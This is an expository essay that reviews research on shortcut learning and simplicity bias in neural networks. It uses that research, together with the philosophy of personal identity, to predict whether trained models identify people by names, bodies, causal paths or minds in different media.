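# Which cue to personal identity will a trained model rely on? Predictions from shortcut learning and simplicity bias

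## What is a learned concept of a person, and which cues could it follow?

A neural network that processes information about people needs some way to sort it by individual. A face-recognition system matches a new photograph to a stored one. A language model asked about Barack Obama should answer with facts about him, not his wife. These systems learn to do this from examples, without being given a definition of "the same person". In nearly all the examples, a person's body, history, memories, character, name and appearance go together, so a network could get most answers right by following any one of them. Two lines of research bear on which one it will follow. Work on shortcut learning studies networks that rely on features that predict the right answer in the training data but fail when circumstances change. Work on simplicity bias studies how trained networks tend to settle on simple functions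 when several fit the data.

### Learning without a definition

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. In supervised training, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes, researchers supply examples paired with correct answers: pictures of animals, say, each labelled with the kind of animal. A learning algorithm starts from some initial weights, measures how far the network's answers deviate from the correct ones, and changes the weights so as to reduce the error, over and over. Given n examples x₁ … xₙ with answers y₁ … yₙ, it looks for weights w that make the average error

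(1/n) · Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where f_w(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i and L measures how wrong that answer is. If photographs of employees, labelled by who is in them, replace the animals, the same procedure produces a network that tells the employees apart. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, and the correct answer is (roughly) the next word.

The formula does not determine how the network arrives at its answers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The survey defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and adds that a network's concepts need not match any category for which people have a word. Researchers look inside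 the model for a "feature", a pattern in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that predicts when the concept is present and also affects what the model does. In a simple picture from Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a language model continues the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" by combining a feature for "Michael" with one for "Jordan" into a single Michael Jordan feature, retrieving the associated feature "plays basketball", and predicting "basketball".

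A person concept is whatever in a trained model makes it treat two appearances, mentions or stages (a stage is a person at a particular time) as the same person or as different people. It may be a separate internal pattern for each individual, a general way of comparing two photographs, or a mix of the two, and it need not resemble any account of persons that a philosopher would accept.

Language models do have something like a learned concept of a person. "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and one individual can go by several names, so a model that only registered strings of letters would mix people up. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well five models' internal representations of names in context clustered by the individual, team or place each name referred to. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the models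 scored 0.8 to 0.9 when several entities shared a name and 0.66 to 0.8 when one entity had several names. Much of the separation came from context. In one model, Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 eight layers later.

Clustering shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervening on individual neurons. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily across varied prompts about that subject, then multiplied its activity by a negative number. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 interventions impaired recall of facts about the matching subject while barely affecting recall about other subjects. Reversing the Obama neuron lowered a measure of recall about Obama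 from 1.0 to 0.123, while the figure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models tested. Because a misspelt name is still a version of the name, the result leaves open whether such a neuron follows the man or a standardized form of his name.

### One person, or two people alike

"Same person" has two meanings, and a model's answers are hard to interpret without knowing which one is meant. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks like its earlier self, but it is numerically identical to it because it is still the same ball. The two meanings are easy to confuse when talking about people.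 Parfit notes that someone may expect not to be the same person after marriage without expecting to die.

*One—But Not the Same*, by Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, shows that people's answers about personal identity depend heavily on how the question is worded. Participants read a story in which a head injury turns a kind man cruel, or a cruel man kind. When asked whether he was still "the same person", participants leaned further towards "different" if he had become worse than if he had improved. When asked how many people the story described, 92.0% answered "one" if he had become worse and 93.1% if he had improved. Asking a language model whether someone is "the same person" is ambiguous in the same way, and may measure a judgement about resemblance.

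The question about person concepts is one of numerical identity, meaning whether there is one individual or two. A model uses resemblance as evidence of this because it can work only from its input.

### Four families of cue

An identity cue is a feature that a model can use to tell which person it is dealing with. Surface cues, such as a name, clothing, hairstyle or account label, can change while the person stays the same. Bodily cues are features of the living body, such as facial structure, build and gait. The causal cue is the continuous chain of cause and effect through space and time that links a person's earlier and later stages. An observer follows it when watching someone walk across a room. Psychological cues are memories, beliefs, values, character, and habits of thought and expression. A model can use only the cues in its input. A photograph contains a face and a coat but no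 memories. Plain text can contain memories and a writing style, but it can only describe a body.

Bodily, causal and psychological cues each have a counterpart in the philosophy of personal identity, where philosophers dispute the criterion of identity. A criterion is what being the same person consists in, whereas a cue is evidence we use to recognise someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, a court rightly relies on matching fingerprints as evidence. Fingerprints cannot be the criterion, though, because a person could survive without fingers and somebody else could have the same prints.

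Defenders of the bodily view, including Bernard Williams and Eric Olson, hold that a person persists as a body or a living organism. Williams devised the case of Charlie, whose memories are replaced by accurate apparent memories of Guy Fawkes's life. On a bodily view, he is still Charlie, with new memories. Olson argues that we are human animals. On the usual understanding of animals, this implies that if surgeons moved someone's brain into another head, the person would stay behind with an empty skull, which many people find hard to accept. Parfit's version of the physical criterion avoids this implication by requiring only that enough of the brain continue to exist as the brain of a living person.

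Psychological views descend from John Locke, whom philosophers usually read as tying identity to memory. Direct memory fails as a criterion because it can lead to a contradiction. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer, and the lawyer may have remembered paying a library fine as a student, but the old woman may have forgotten the fine. The old woman would then be the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the student, but the old woman would not be the student. Parfit avoids this by appealing to overlapping chains of connection, and he counts lasting beliefs, desires, intentions and character traits as well as memories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of the psychological view.

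Causation matters to both camps. Parfit imagines a climber who falls and is knocked unconscious, hears afterwards what his companion shouted just before the fall, and years later seems to remember the shout itself. The apparent memory is accurate, but it isn't a real memory because it was caused by the later report. Psychological theorists disagree about whether the cause must be the normal one, which runs through a continuing brain, or can be any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Robert Nozick made the link between stages central to his view, on which a later person is me if he or she is my closest continuer. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, explains that a continuer's properties must grow out of the earlier person's properties, be caused by them, or be explained by them in some other way. Closeness is roughly a weighted sum over several dimensions, and Cooper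 (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, stresses that for Nozick each person partly sets the weights. If two continuers tie, neither is the closest, so strictly speaking neither is the original person.

### Ana and her copy

Cues to a person's identity can conflict. Suppose that a machine scans a woman called Ana, then makes a new body with a different face, build and gait, and a brain that carries all her memories and her character. The copy wakes and goes on living under the name Ana. The original is unharmed and lives on under a new name. This is a variant of Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which a scanner on Earth leaves a traveller alive after sending his blueprint to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact replica of him. Unlike that replica, Ana's copy does not look like the original, so face and memory can point to different people.

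| Cue | Whom it picks out as Ana | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (the name) | The copy | She goes by "Ana"; the original now has another name |
| Bodily | The original | She has Ana's face, build and gait |
| Causal | The original | An unbroken path leads to her from Ana before the scan; the copy's path begins at the machine |
| Psychological | Both, at first | Both have Ana's memories and character; they drift apart as their lives diverge |

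The philosophical criteria lead to slightly different verdicts. On a bodily view, the original is Ana. A psychological theorist who requires continuity to have its normal cause agrees, because the copy got her memories through a scanner. A theorist who accepts any reliable cause has to say that both women are psychologically continuous with Ana. Since one person cannot be two, such theorists usually add a rule against branching, which implies that neither woman is Ana. On that rule, the scan ended Ana's existence without hurting her, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hard to believe. Nozick's view favours the original if body or path carries some weight, and results in a tie if only psychology counts. Parfit thinks that the traveller on Earth and his replica are different people, but that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival.

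Among the cues in the table, only the name picks out the copy and not the original. So a model that labels the copy as Ana and the original as not Ana is probably following a surface cue, at least if it has processed the information that the original is alive and remembers everything. An answer in favour of the original is less informative, because body and causal path both pick her out. Separating these two cues requires other cases, such as an identical twin, who has the same face but a different history, or surgery that alters the face of one continuous person.

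### Why ordinary data leaves the choice open

Real-life records contain no cases like Ana's. Nearly everyone in a photograph, biography or database has had one body, one history, one mind and a fairly stable name. Parfit notes that the criteria for personal identity conflict over imaginary cases but agree about most actual people, and would begin to disagree only if, for instance, people started to use teletransporters. The criteria agree because memories and character normally depend on a continuing brain, and the brain stays in its body, so following the body also means following the mind.

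Most exceptions separate only one cue from the others. People change their clothes daily and sometimes change their names when they marry. Namesakes share a name, twins share a face, and amnesia removes memories but leaves the other cues intact. Such examples can teach a network that clothing or a name is a fallible cue, but they almost never put one person's mind in another person's body. Willard Van Orman Quine doubted that even our own words settle such cases, because he thought words have no logical force beyond what past needs have given them. Parfit replied that most of us still have strong beliefs about these cases. Quine's doubt applies at least as strongly to a trained network, although a language model's training text does include stories about copies and teletransporters.

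The agreement among cues is also specific to creatures like us. Beckmann and Butlin discuss what would count as one mind in a language model, where the candidates routinely diverge. Successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in different states, one chip may handle many conversations at once, and the same weights may produce very different characters.

Human data do little to determine which cue a network uses to identify people. Suppose one function identifies people by their bodies and another by their names. If the two give the same answer on every training example, their average errors are equal, so the data don't favor either one. If they differ on one example in a thousand, and each wrong answer counts as 1, their average errors differ by at most a thousandth. Which function the network learns then depends largely on other things, such as how easily it can extract each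 cue from its input.

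## What decides which cue a network uses when several would work?

Researchers use two properties of each cue to explain which one a network relies on when several would work. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input, regardless of how predictive it is. In photographs of water birds, the lake in the background may be slightly less predictive than the bird's feet, but more available because it fills far more of the picture.

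In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) illustrate a shortcut with a network that relies on texture and may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its skin. They trace the usual definition, that a shortcut works in training but fails when circumstances change, to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They also list two rival definitions, on which a shortcut is either a feature whose link with the right answer is not causal or a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt.

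Simplicity bias is a preference for simple functions. It is a common explanation of why large networks usually do well on new examples, even though they could memorise the ones they were trained on. It also helps explain shortcuts, since a shortcut is often the simplest rule that works. However, "simple" has no agreed meaning, and much of the research below is an attempt to define it precisely.

### Early experiments

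Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with the task of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is more complicated but almost never fails. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed for a boundary between the two classes. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie on one side of a point, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

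One study trained networks on data containing one simple feature and many complex ones, each perfectly predictive. Scrambling the simple feature in the test data reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features. In an image version, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the photographs. Even when the simple feature had 95% predictive power and the complex features had 100%, the networks used only the simple one and stayed at about 95% accuracy.

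Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so experimenters used these artificial datasets, in which they could define the features themselves.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that the cue a network will use is often predictable before training starts. They passed images of coloured, textured shapes through networks with random weights and tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the activations. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the answer equally well. The trained networks followed the same order, representing colour better than shape and shape better than texture. Sometimes the less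 well represented property became harder to read than it had been before training.

In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature but not the hard one, which required an exclusive-or computation. The hard feature matched the right answer 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80%.

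### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in natural data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a data generator that controls each independently.

The generator starts with a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers. One of them, z_s, is the potential shortcut and the other, z_c, is the core feature. Each comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on y·μ_s or y·μ_c. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, so the feature's predictivity is

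ρᵢ = P(y = sign(zᵢ)) = Φ(μᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. In the main experiments the two numbers also had a covariance of 0.6 within each class.

The network never receives the hidden numbers directly. The generator multiplies each one by an amplification factor α, places it along a random direction w in a space of 100 dimensions, and adds the results:

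x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c

Amplification represents a feature that is large in the input or repeated many times. Nesting also affects availability. Before the addition, the generator can pass a feature through several layers of a fixed, random, nonlinear network, which a trained network must then undo to recover the feature. Neither operation changes how predictive the feature is.

To see which feature a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues gave it 900 test inputs covering a grid of values of z_s and z_c, including many on which the two disagree. They defined

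reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷᵢ·sign(z_s,ᵢ)| − |Σ ŷᵢ·sign(z_c,ᵢ)| )

where n is the number of test inputs and ŷᵢ is the network's decision on input i. If the decisions are coded as 0 and 1, the score runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

Some reliance on a shortcut is reasonable, because it carries information. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a covariance of 0.6, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The researchers therefore subtracted that classifier's score:

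shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more amplified one. They also showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature (0.85 against 0.9) but 64 times more amplified. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. However, the score measures departure from the optimal classifier, so a positive value does not by itself prove that the shortcut decided most of the answers. The earlier result with binary strings is more direct evidence of which feature the networks relied on, because that experiment compared how much they used each one.

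For the same data, deeper networks had a larger bias, as did networks with nonlinear activation functions. These functions are operations applied between layers, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks with only linear layers were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Networks also preferred a shallowly embedded feature to a deeply embedded one.

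The next test used images, each containing a circle whose colour carried the shortcut and a square whose colour carried the core feature. Availability was now the number of pixels each shape covered. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, became more biased towards the circle as the circle's relative size grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

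Photographs of birds gave a similar result. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the networks rely more on the bird.

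### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain why amplification matters even though a network could cancel it by using smaller weights. Training a very wide network by gradient descent closely resembles a simpler procedure that predicts the answer for a new input from similar training examples. The kernel measures this similarity and depends on the network's architecture. For a linear network, it is the inner product of two inputs.

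They calculated how much the predictions change when one feature is stretched. In a linear network, both features have the same influence at any amplification. In a ReLU network, the difference in influence has the same sign as

α_s²·μ_s² − α_c²·μ_c²

so the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation has more influence. If the features are equally predictive, that is always the more amplified one. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut comes out ahead once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The formula gives the direction of the effect and says little about its size. The derivation covers two-layer networks, assumes that the data within each class vary little, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

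Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the same kernel to study another source of shortcuts, an imbalance in the data. A kernel divides whatever a network has to learn into independent patterns, its eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The remaining error on pattern i shrinks during training in proportion to

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate, λᵢ the eigenvalue and t the training time. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first. In their model the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut attribute. Patterns that pick out these large clusters have large eigenvalues.

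The advantage persists when training is complete. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the pattern for cluster k has the size

w_k = π_k / (v + π_k)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 1, a cluster containing 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one containing 10% gets 0.09. With v = 0.01 the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The majority dominates only if examples within a cluster differ considerably, as they do in real photographs. For this reason Lim and colleagues consider the small-variance assumption in the earlier analysis risky.

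Lim and colleagues' formula describes a linear network, the kind that Hermann and colleagues found to be relatively unbiased. The two results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal linear classifier's reliance from the network's, while Lim and colleagues calculate what the optimal linear function itself relies on. A linear network can match the best linear rule and still depend heavily on an attribute that most of its training examples share.

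Lim and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that networks use shortcuts because training pushes examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. They analysed a method that limits this push by penalising large outputs, and the preference for the shortcut remained. In a pretrained ResNet-18 fitted to photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, the shortcut labels aligned better with the kernel's leading patterns than the correct labels did.

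### The cost of a rule in bits

None of these formulas includes the number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make that number central. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule p, which takes L(p) bits. The receiver can then use the rule to predict each label, and the sender needs only −log₂ p(y|x) further bits to specify the correct one. This number is small when the rule gave the correct label a high probability. The total, a two-part description length, is

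J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

On average, over datasets of N examples, this becomes

L(p) + N·(H + D(p))

H is the number of bits needed per label even with the true probabilities, because the labels are partly random. D(p) is the number of extra bits needed per label when using p in place of the true probabilities. H is the same for every rule, so the best rule minimises L(p) + N·D(p).

The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data. With few examples, a rule that is cheap to state wins even if it is often wrong. With many, the cost of its errors mounts up until a more accurate rule becomes worth its length. For a simple rule s and a complex, more accurate rule c, setting the two totals equal gives the size of dataset at which the preference changes:

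N* = (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c))

The change comes later when the gap in complexity is larger, and earlier when the gap in accuracy is larger. If both rules are equally accurate, the denominator is zero and no amount of data favours the complex one. This is true of cues to a person's identity that agree in every example.

To estimate L(p) for a neural network, Marty and colleagues trained one on a small set of examples, recorded its loss on the next block, retrained it on the enlarged set, and repeated this until it stopped improving. They took the rule's length to be the total extra loss along the way, compared with the final network's loss. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. A rule's length depends on the architecture, the training method and any earlier training, so availability can affect the formula through L(p).

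### Coloured digits, and when more data hurts

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit in a picture was below 5. The digit's shape was the reliable feature. Its colour also predicted the answer, but red meant "5 or more" in one group of pictures and "below 5" in the other. Some versions added a third feature, a pattern in the last column of pixels, drawn from a different bank of random patterns for each group. A network that memorised the patterns could use them to identify a picture's group, and then predict the answer from the colour.

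In the first scenario there were no informative patterns, and three quarters of the pictures came from one group. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape was always right. Encoding each label therefore takes 0.81 bits with the best colour rule and none with a perfect shape rule. If the shape rule took 1,000 bits more to state (an invented figure), the switch from colour to shape would come at 1,000/0.81, or about 1,230 examples. As this predicts, the trained networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful.

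In the second scenario, more data eventually made the networks less robust, contrary to the usual advice. The two groups were now equally large, so colour alone was useless. Flipping 15% of the labels limited any rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. Combining colour with the pixel patterns gave the right answer every time, but required memorising 100 patterns. The networks' reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then declined as they switched to the patterns. The switch raised their accuracy on similar pictures but made them depend on a cue that would fail in a new group with unfamiliar patterns. The theory thus implies a range of data sizes below which a network uses a crude shortcut and above which it uses an elaborate one.

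The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations. Larger banks of patterns delayed the switch, and networks stopped using noisier features sooner. The theory implies a sudden change from one feature to another, but the networks changed gradually and used a mixture of both near the switching point. The experiments were also limited to small networks with two hidden layers, because measuring description length requires training many networks from scratch.

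### Does the bias depend on how a network is trained?

Several recent studies suggest that simplicity bias is adjustable. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, altered it in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They measured the bias as the ratio of a model's sensitivity to coarse variation in an image to its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoothing one model's activation functions raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias coped better with images unlike those in their training data but were less resistant to deliberate attacks, so the best strength depends on the task.

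*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified version of the attention mechanism used in language models. Under ordinary gradient descent, this mechanism learned one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose close neighbours also give a low error, spread the learning more evenly. Repeating or augmenting the examples that a small model learned late had a similar effect, and improved the accuracy of several small language models on mathematical problems by up to 18% in relative terms.

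Li and colleagues studied the effect of batch size, the number of examples a network uses to calculate each update. On coloured digits, their network learned colour quickly, and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, and smaller batches weakened it. In their theory, using the whole dataset for each update favours shortcuts, whereas using small random batches favours core features. They assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two kinds of feature.

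### The dispute over texture

The best-known example of a shortcut in image recognition, reliance on texture, is disputed. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. A test like this, in which the cues point to different answers, is called a cue-conflict test.

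Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test favoured texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it still contained fragments of outline and colour. The human participants chose their answers from icons that showed silhouettes. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, texture had a larger pixel footprint and so was more available.

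Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel but leaves the texture within each piece intact. People kept 76% in that condition. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, so a good deal of the standard model's weakness came from its training.

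A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when both are present at particular strengths, while removing a cue measures how well the network performs without it. A network may follow texture in a conflict and still perform well when texture is missing. The new results weaken the claim that these networks depend mainly on texture, but they don't affect the findings of the controlled experiments on availability. The advantage of a texture that fills the whole picture is what we would expect from those experiments.

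### Where the accounts predict different things

When a simple cue and a complex one are equally predictive, the kernel account and the compression account usually both favour the one that is easier to learn. When the complex cue is more predictive, they disagree about the effect of a larger dataset. In the kernel formula of Hermann and colleagues, adding examples of the same kind doesn't change which cue is favoured, because the formula depends only on amplification and class separation. The compression account always favours the more accurate rule once there are enough examples.

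In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a feature with 95% predictive power over features with 100%. The dataset may simply have been too small, in which case the result doesn't contradict the compression account, as it appears to. The simple feature left about a tenth of the labels undetermined, so encoding the labels would take roughly 0.1 extra bits per label. Switching to the complex rule would then require ten examples for every extra bit in that rule, which could be many more than a network needs to learn the complex features on their own. Training the same networks on far larger datasets would help settle this.

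Li and colleagues also predict that, when the dataset is fixed, smaller batches will shift a network towards the core feature. The compression formula has no separate term for batch size, so it can explain such a shift only if smaller batches change how many examples the network needs to learn each rule. Researchers could measure that number separately for each batch size and check whether it predicts the shift.

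## What do these results predict about cues to personal identity?

Judging by predictivity, availability and description length, networks should use different cues to identify people in different media. Names are easy to extract from text but absent from most photographs. A person's path through space is easy to follow in a video but impossible to see in a still image.

### Ratings by medium

The ratings in this table are reasoned estimates, not measurements. They apply to a network that starts from random weights and has to classify whether two appearances belong to the same person. Each cell lists predictivity, availability and description length, in that order. Message logs are records of what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) write to each other and to people.

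| Medium | Surface | Bodily | Causal | Psychological | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | High, high, short | Low, low, long | High, low, long | Medium, low, long | Name |
| Still images | High within a day but low across days, high, short | High, medium, medium | Absent | Low, low, long | Clothing within a day, face across days |
| Video | High within a clip, high, short | High, medium, medium | Very high within a shot, medium, short | Low, low, long | Path or clothing within a shot, face across recordings |
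| Message logs | Very high, very high, very short | Absent | Medium, low, long | Medium, low, long | Account label |

In text, a network can compare two names by doing little more than checking whether the strings match. A life history also predicts identity very well, because few people share the same birthplace, jobs and marriages, but the facts are often scattered over many pages. Physical descriptions are vague, and "tall, with grey eyes" fits thousands of people.

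In photographs, clothing usually covers more pixels than the face, and Hermann and colleagues found that a model can rely on a feature that covers more pixels even when it is moderately less predictive. Clothing loses most of its predictivity once the training data include the same people on different days. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015) provides a partial check on these ratings. Its classifiers named people with 74% accuracy from the face alone, 81% from the full body, 85% from the upper body, and 91% from all regions together. The larger regions gave higher accuracy than the face, but they mix clothing with build. Each region was also tested on its own, and a network given the whole picture might still rely on a less accurate one.

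In a continuous video shot, people move only a short distance between frames, so position is nearly enough to tell them apart. A cut removes that cue. In a message log, the account label appears on every message in the same format, which makes it the easiest cue in the table to learn. The label can also outlast the agent behind it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) argues that a surviving account and chat history are not enough for complete identity continuity. It distinguishes what a system technically preserves, the evidence of continuity a user receives, and what the user concludes. Like the user, a network trained on logs receives only the evidence.

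### How many separating cases a deeper rule needs

A separating case is an example in which identity cues that normally agree point to different people. Some invented numbers show how much depends on such cases. Suppose that a surface rule takes 1,000 bits to state and a deeper rule takes 50,000. The two rules agree on ordinary examples. In one example out of every 1,000, however, the surface rule gives the right answer a probability of only 1/32, which costs it 5 extra bits. Its average extra cost is then 0.005 bits per example. By the compression formula of Marty and colleagues, the deeper rule wins after

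N* = (50,000 − 1,000) / 0.005 = 9.8 million examples

| Share of separating cases | Extra cost of the surface rule per example | Examples needed | Separating cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 bits | 9.8 million | 9,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000005 bits | 9.8 billion | 9,800 |
| None | 0 bits | The deeper rule never wins | None exist |

The first two rows both require 9,800 separating cases (49,000 bits divided by 5 bits per case). Ordinary examples take the same number of bits to encode under both rules, so they don't affect the comparison. Collecting ten times as many photographs helps only if the new ones include more separating cases.

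Even 9,800 cases may not be enough if they repeat each other. Suppose they all come from 100 pairs of famous namesakes, and a 50-bit exception is enough to tell each pair apart. The network could then keep the surface rule and add 100 exceptions, using 6,000 bits in total instead of 50,000. The deeper rule saves bits only when the exceptions are too varied to fit in a short list.

An experiment with artificial data shows a similar pattern. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. At first, every positive sequence contained the number 2 and had a second feature, which determined the answer. They then replaced some of the 200,000 examples with separating cases, which contained a 2 but lacked the second feature. Detecting the 2 took about 400 bits to learn. When the second feature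 was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once separating cases formed 0.1% of the data. When the second feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which took about 398,000 bits to learn, the network failed even with a large share of separating cases.

The compression formula gives the same result. Even if half of the examples are separating cases, a rule that relies on the 2 wastes only about 138,000 bits over the whole dataset, fewer than it takes to describe the harder rule. The comparison is rough because overfitting inflated some of the measured lengths.

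### What the ordinary exceptions leave together

Real data do contain cases that separate cues, such as namesakes, disguises and changes of name, but in these cases each person's body, history and mind stay together. The same is true of identical twins, because each twin has their own living body, history and mind, even though a rule that compares faces can fail to tell them apart.

All of these cases add some bits to the total for a rule based on appearance or names. They don't distinguish between a rule that tracks the living body, one that tracks the causal path, and one that tracks the mind, because all three give the right answer every time. The choice between these three therefore depends only on their description length, however much data of this kind the network receives.

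The compression account thus predicts that a network will rely on the simplest surface cue when few training cases separate the cues, and will move to a deeper cue when many varied cases do. It will move only as far as the simplest cue that handles those cases. This is probably a detailed comparison of faces in photographs, a person's path combined with their face in video, and a set of recorded life events in text.

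Amnesia, dementia and drastic changes of character are a partial exception, because the mind changes while the body and its path remain continuous. The patient's family and doctors usually go on using the same name, so a rule that requires continuous memory predicts these cases less well. Ordinary data are therefore slight evidence against that rule.

Apart from stories, the data contain no one like Ana's copy, who has Ana's memories and character in a different body. A network that identifies people by their faces would classify the copy as someone else, and one that identifies them by their memories would classify her as Ana, though both could identify millions of ordinary people without error. More photographs and biographies of ordinary people would not show which answer is right or change either network's answer.

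### One hidden variable for each person

The argument so far assumes that a network learns one of several rules, each based on a single family of cues. The network could instead learn one hidden variable for each person, a quantity that never appears in the data but that the network uses to explain the person's name, face, memories and conduct together.

Adding such a variable can make a model shorter. In a textbook example from artint.info's *Learning Belief Networks*, four observed variables, A to D, each have two possible values. If A and B influence C and D only through a hidden variable E, the model needs 10 numbers: one each for A and B, four for E, and two each for C and D. Without E it needs 14, because C then depends directly on A and B, and D depends directly on A, B and C.

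With people, a hidden variable saves more links as the number of cues grows. Suppose a network has to predict any of k cues about someone from any other. Separate rules require k(k − 1) links, one for each ordered pair of cues, while a hidden variable requires 2k, one from each cue to the variable and one back. For three cues, both designs need 6 links. For four cues, separate rules need 12 and a hidden variable needs 8, and for ten cues they need 90 and 20. If every link adds about the same complexity, simplicity bias should favor a hidden variable when a model has to predict many cues about each person.

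However, the name could serve as the hub instead. Linking the nine other cues to and from the name takes only 18 links, two fewer than the hidden variable needs. But a name hub fails for namesakes, aliases and people whose names never appear, so the hidden variable is the better hub only if the data contain enough of these cases, which are common in text.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give precise conditions under which a hidden variable is the natural summary of several observations X₁ … Xₙ. The first condition, mediation, is that the observations are independent of each other once the hidden variable Λ is known:

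P(X₁ … Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that each observation nearly determines Λ by itself:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

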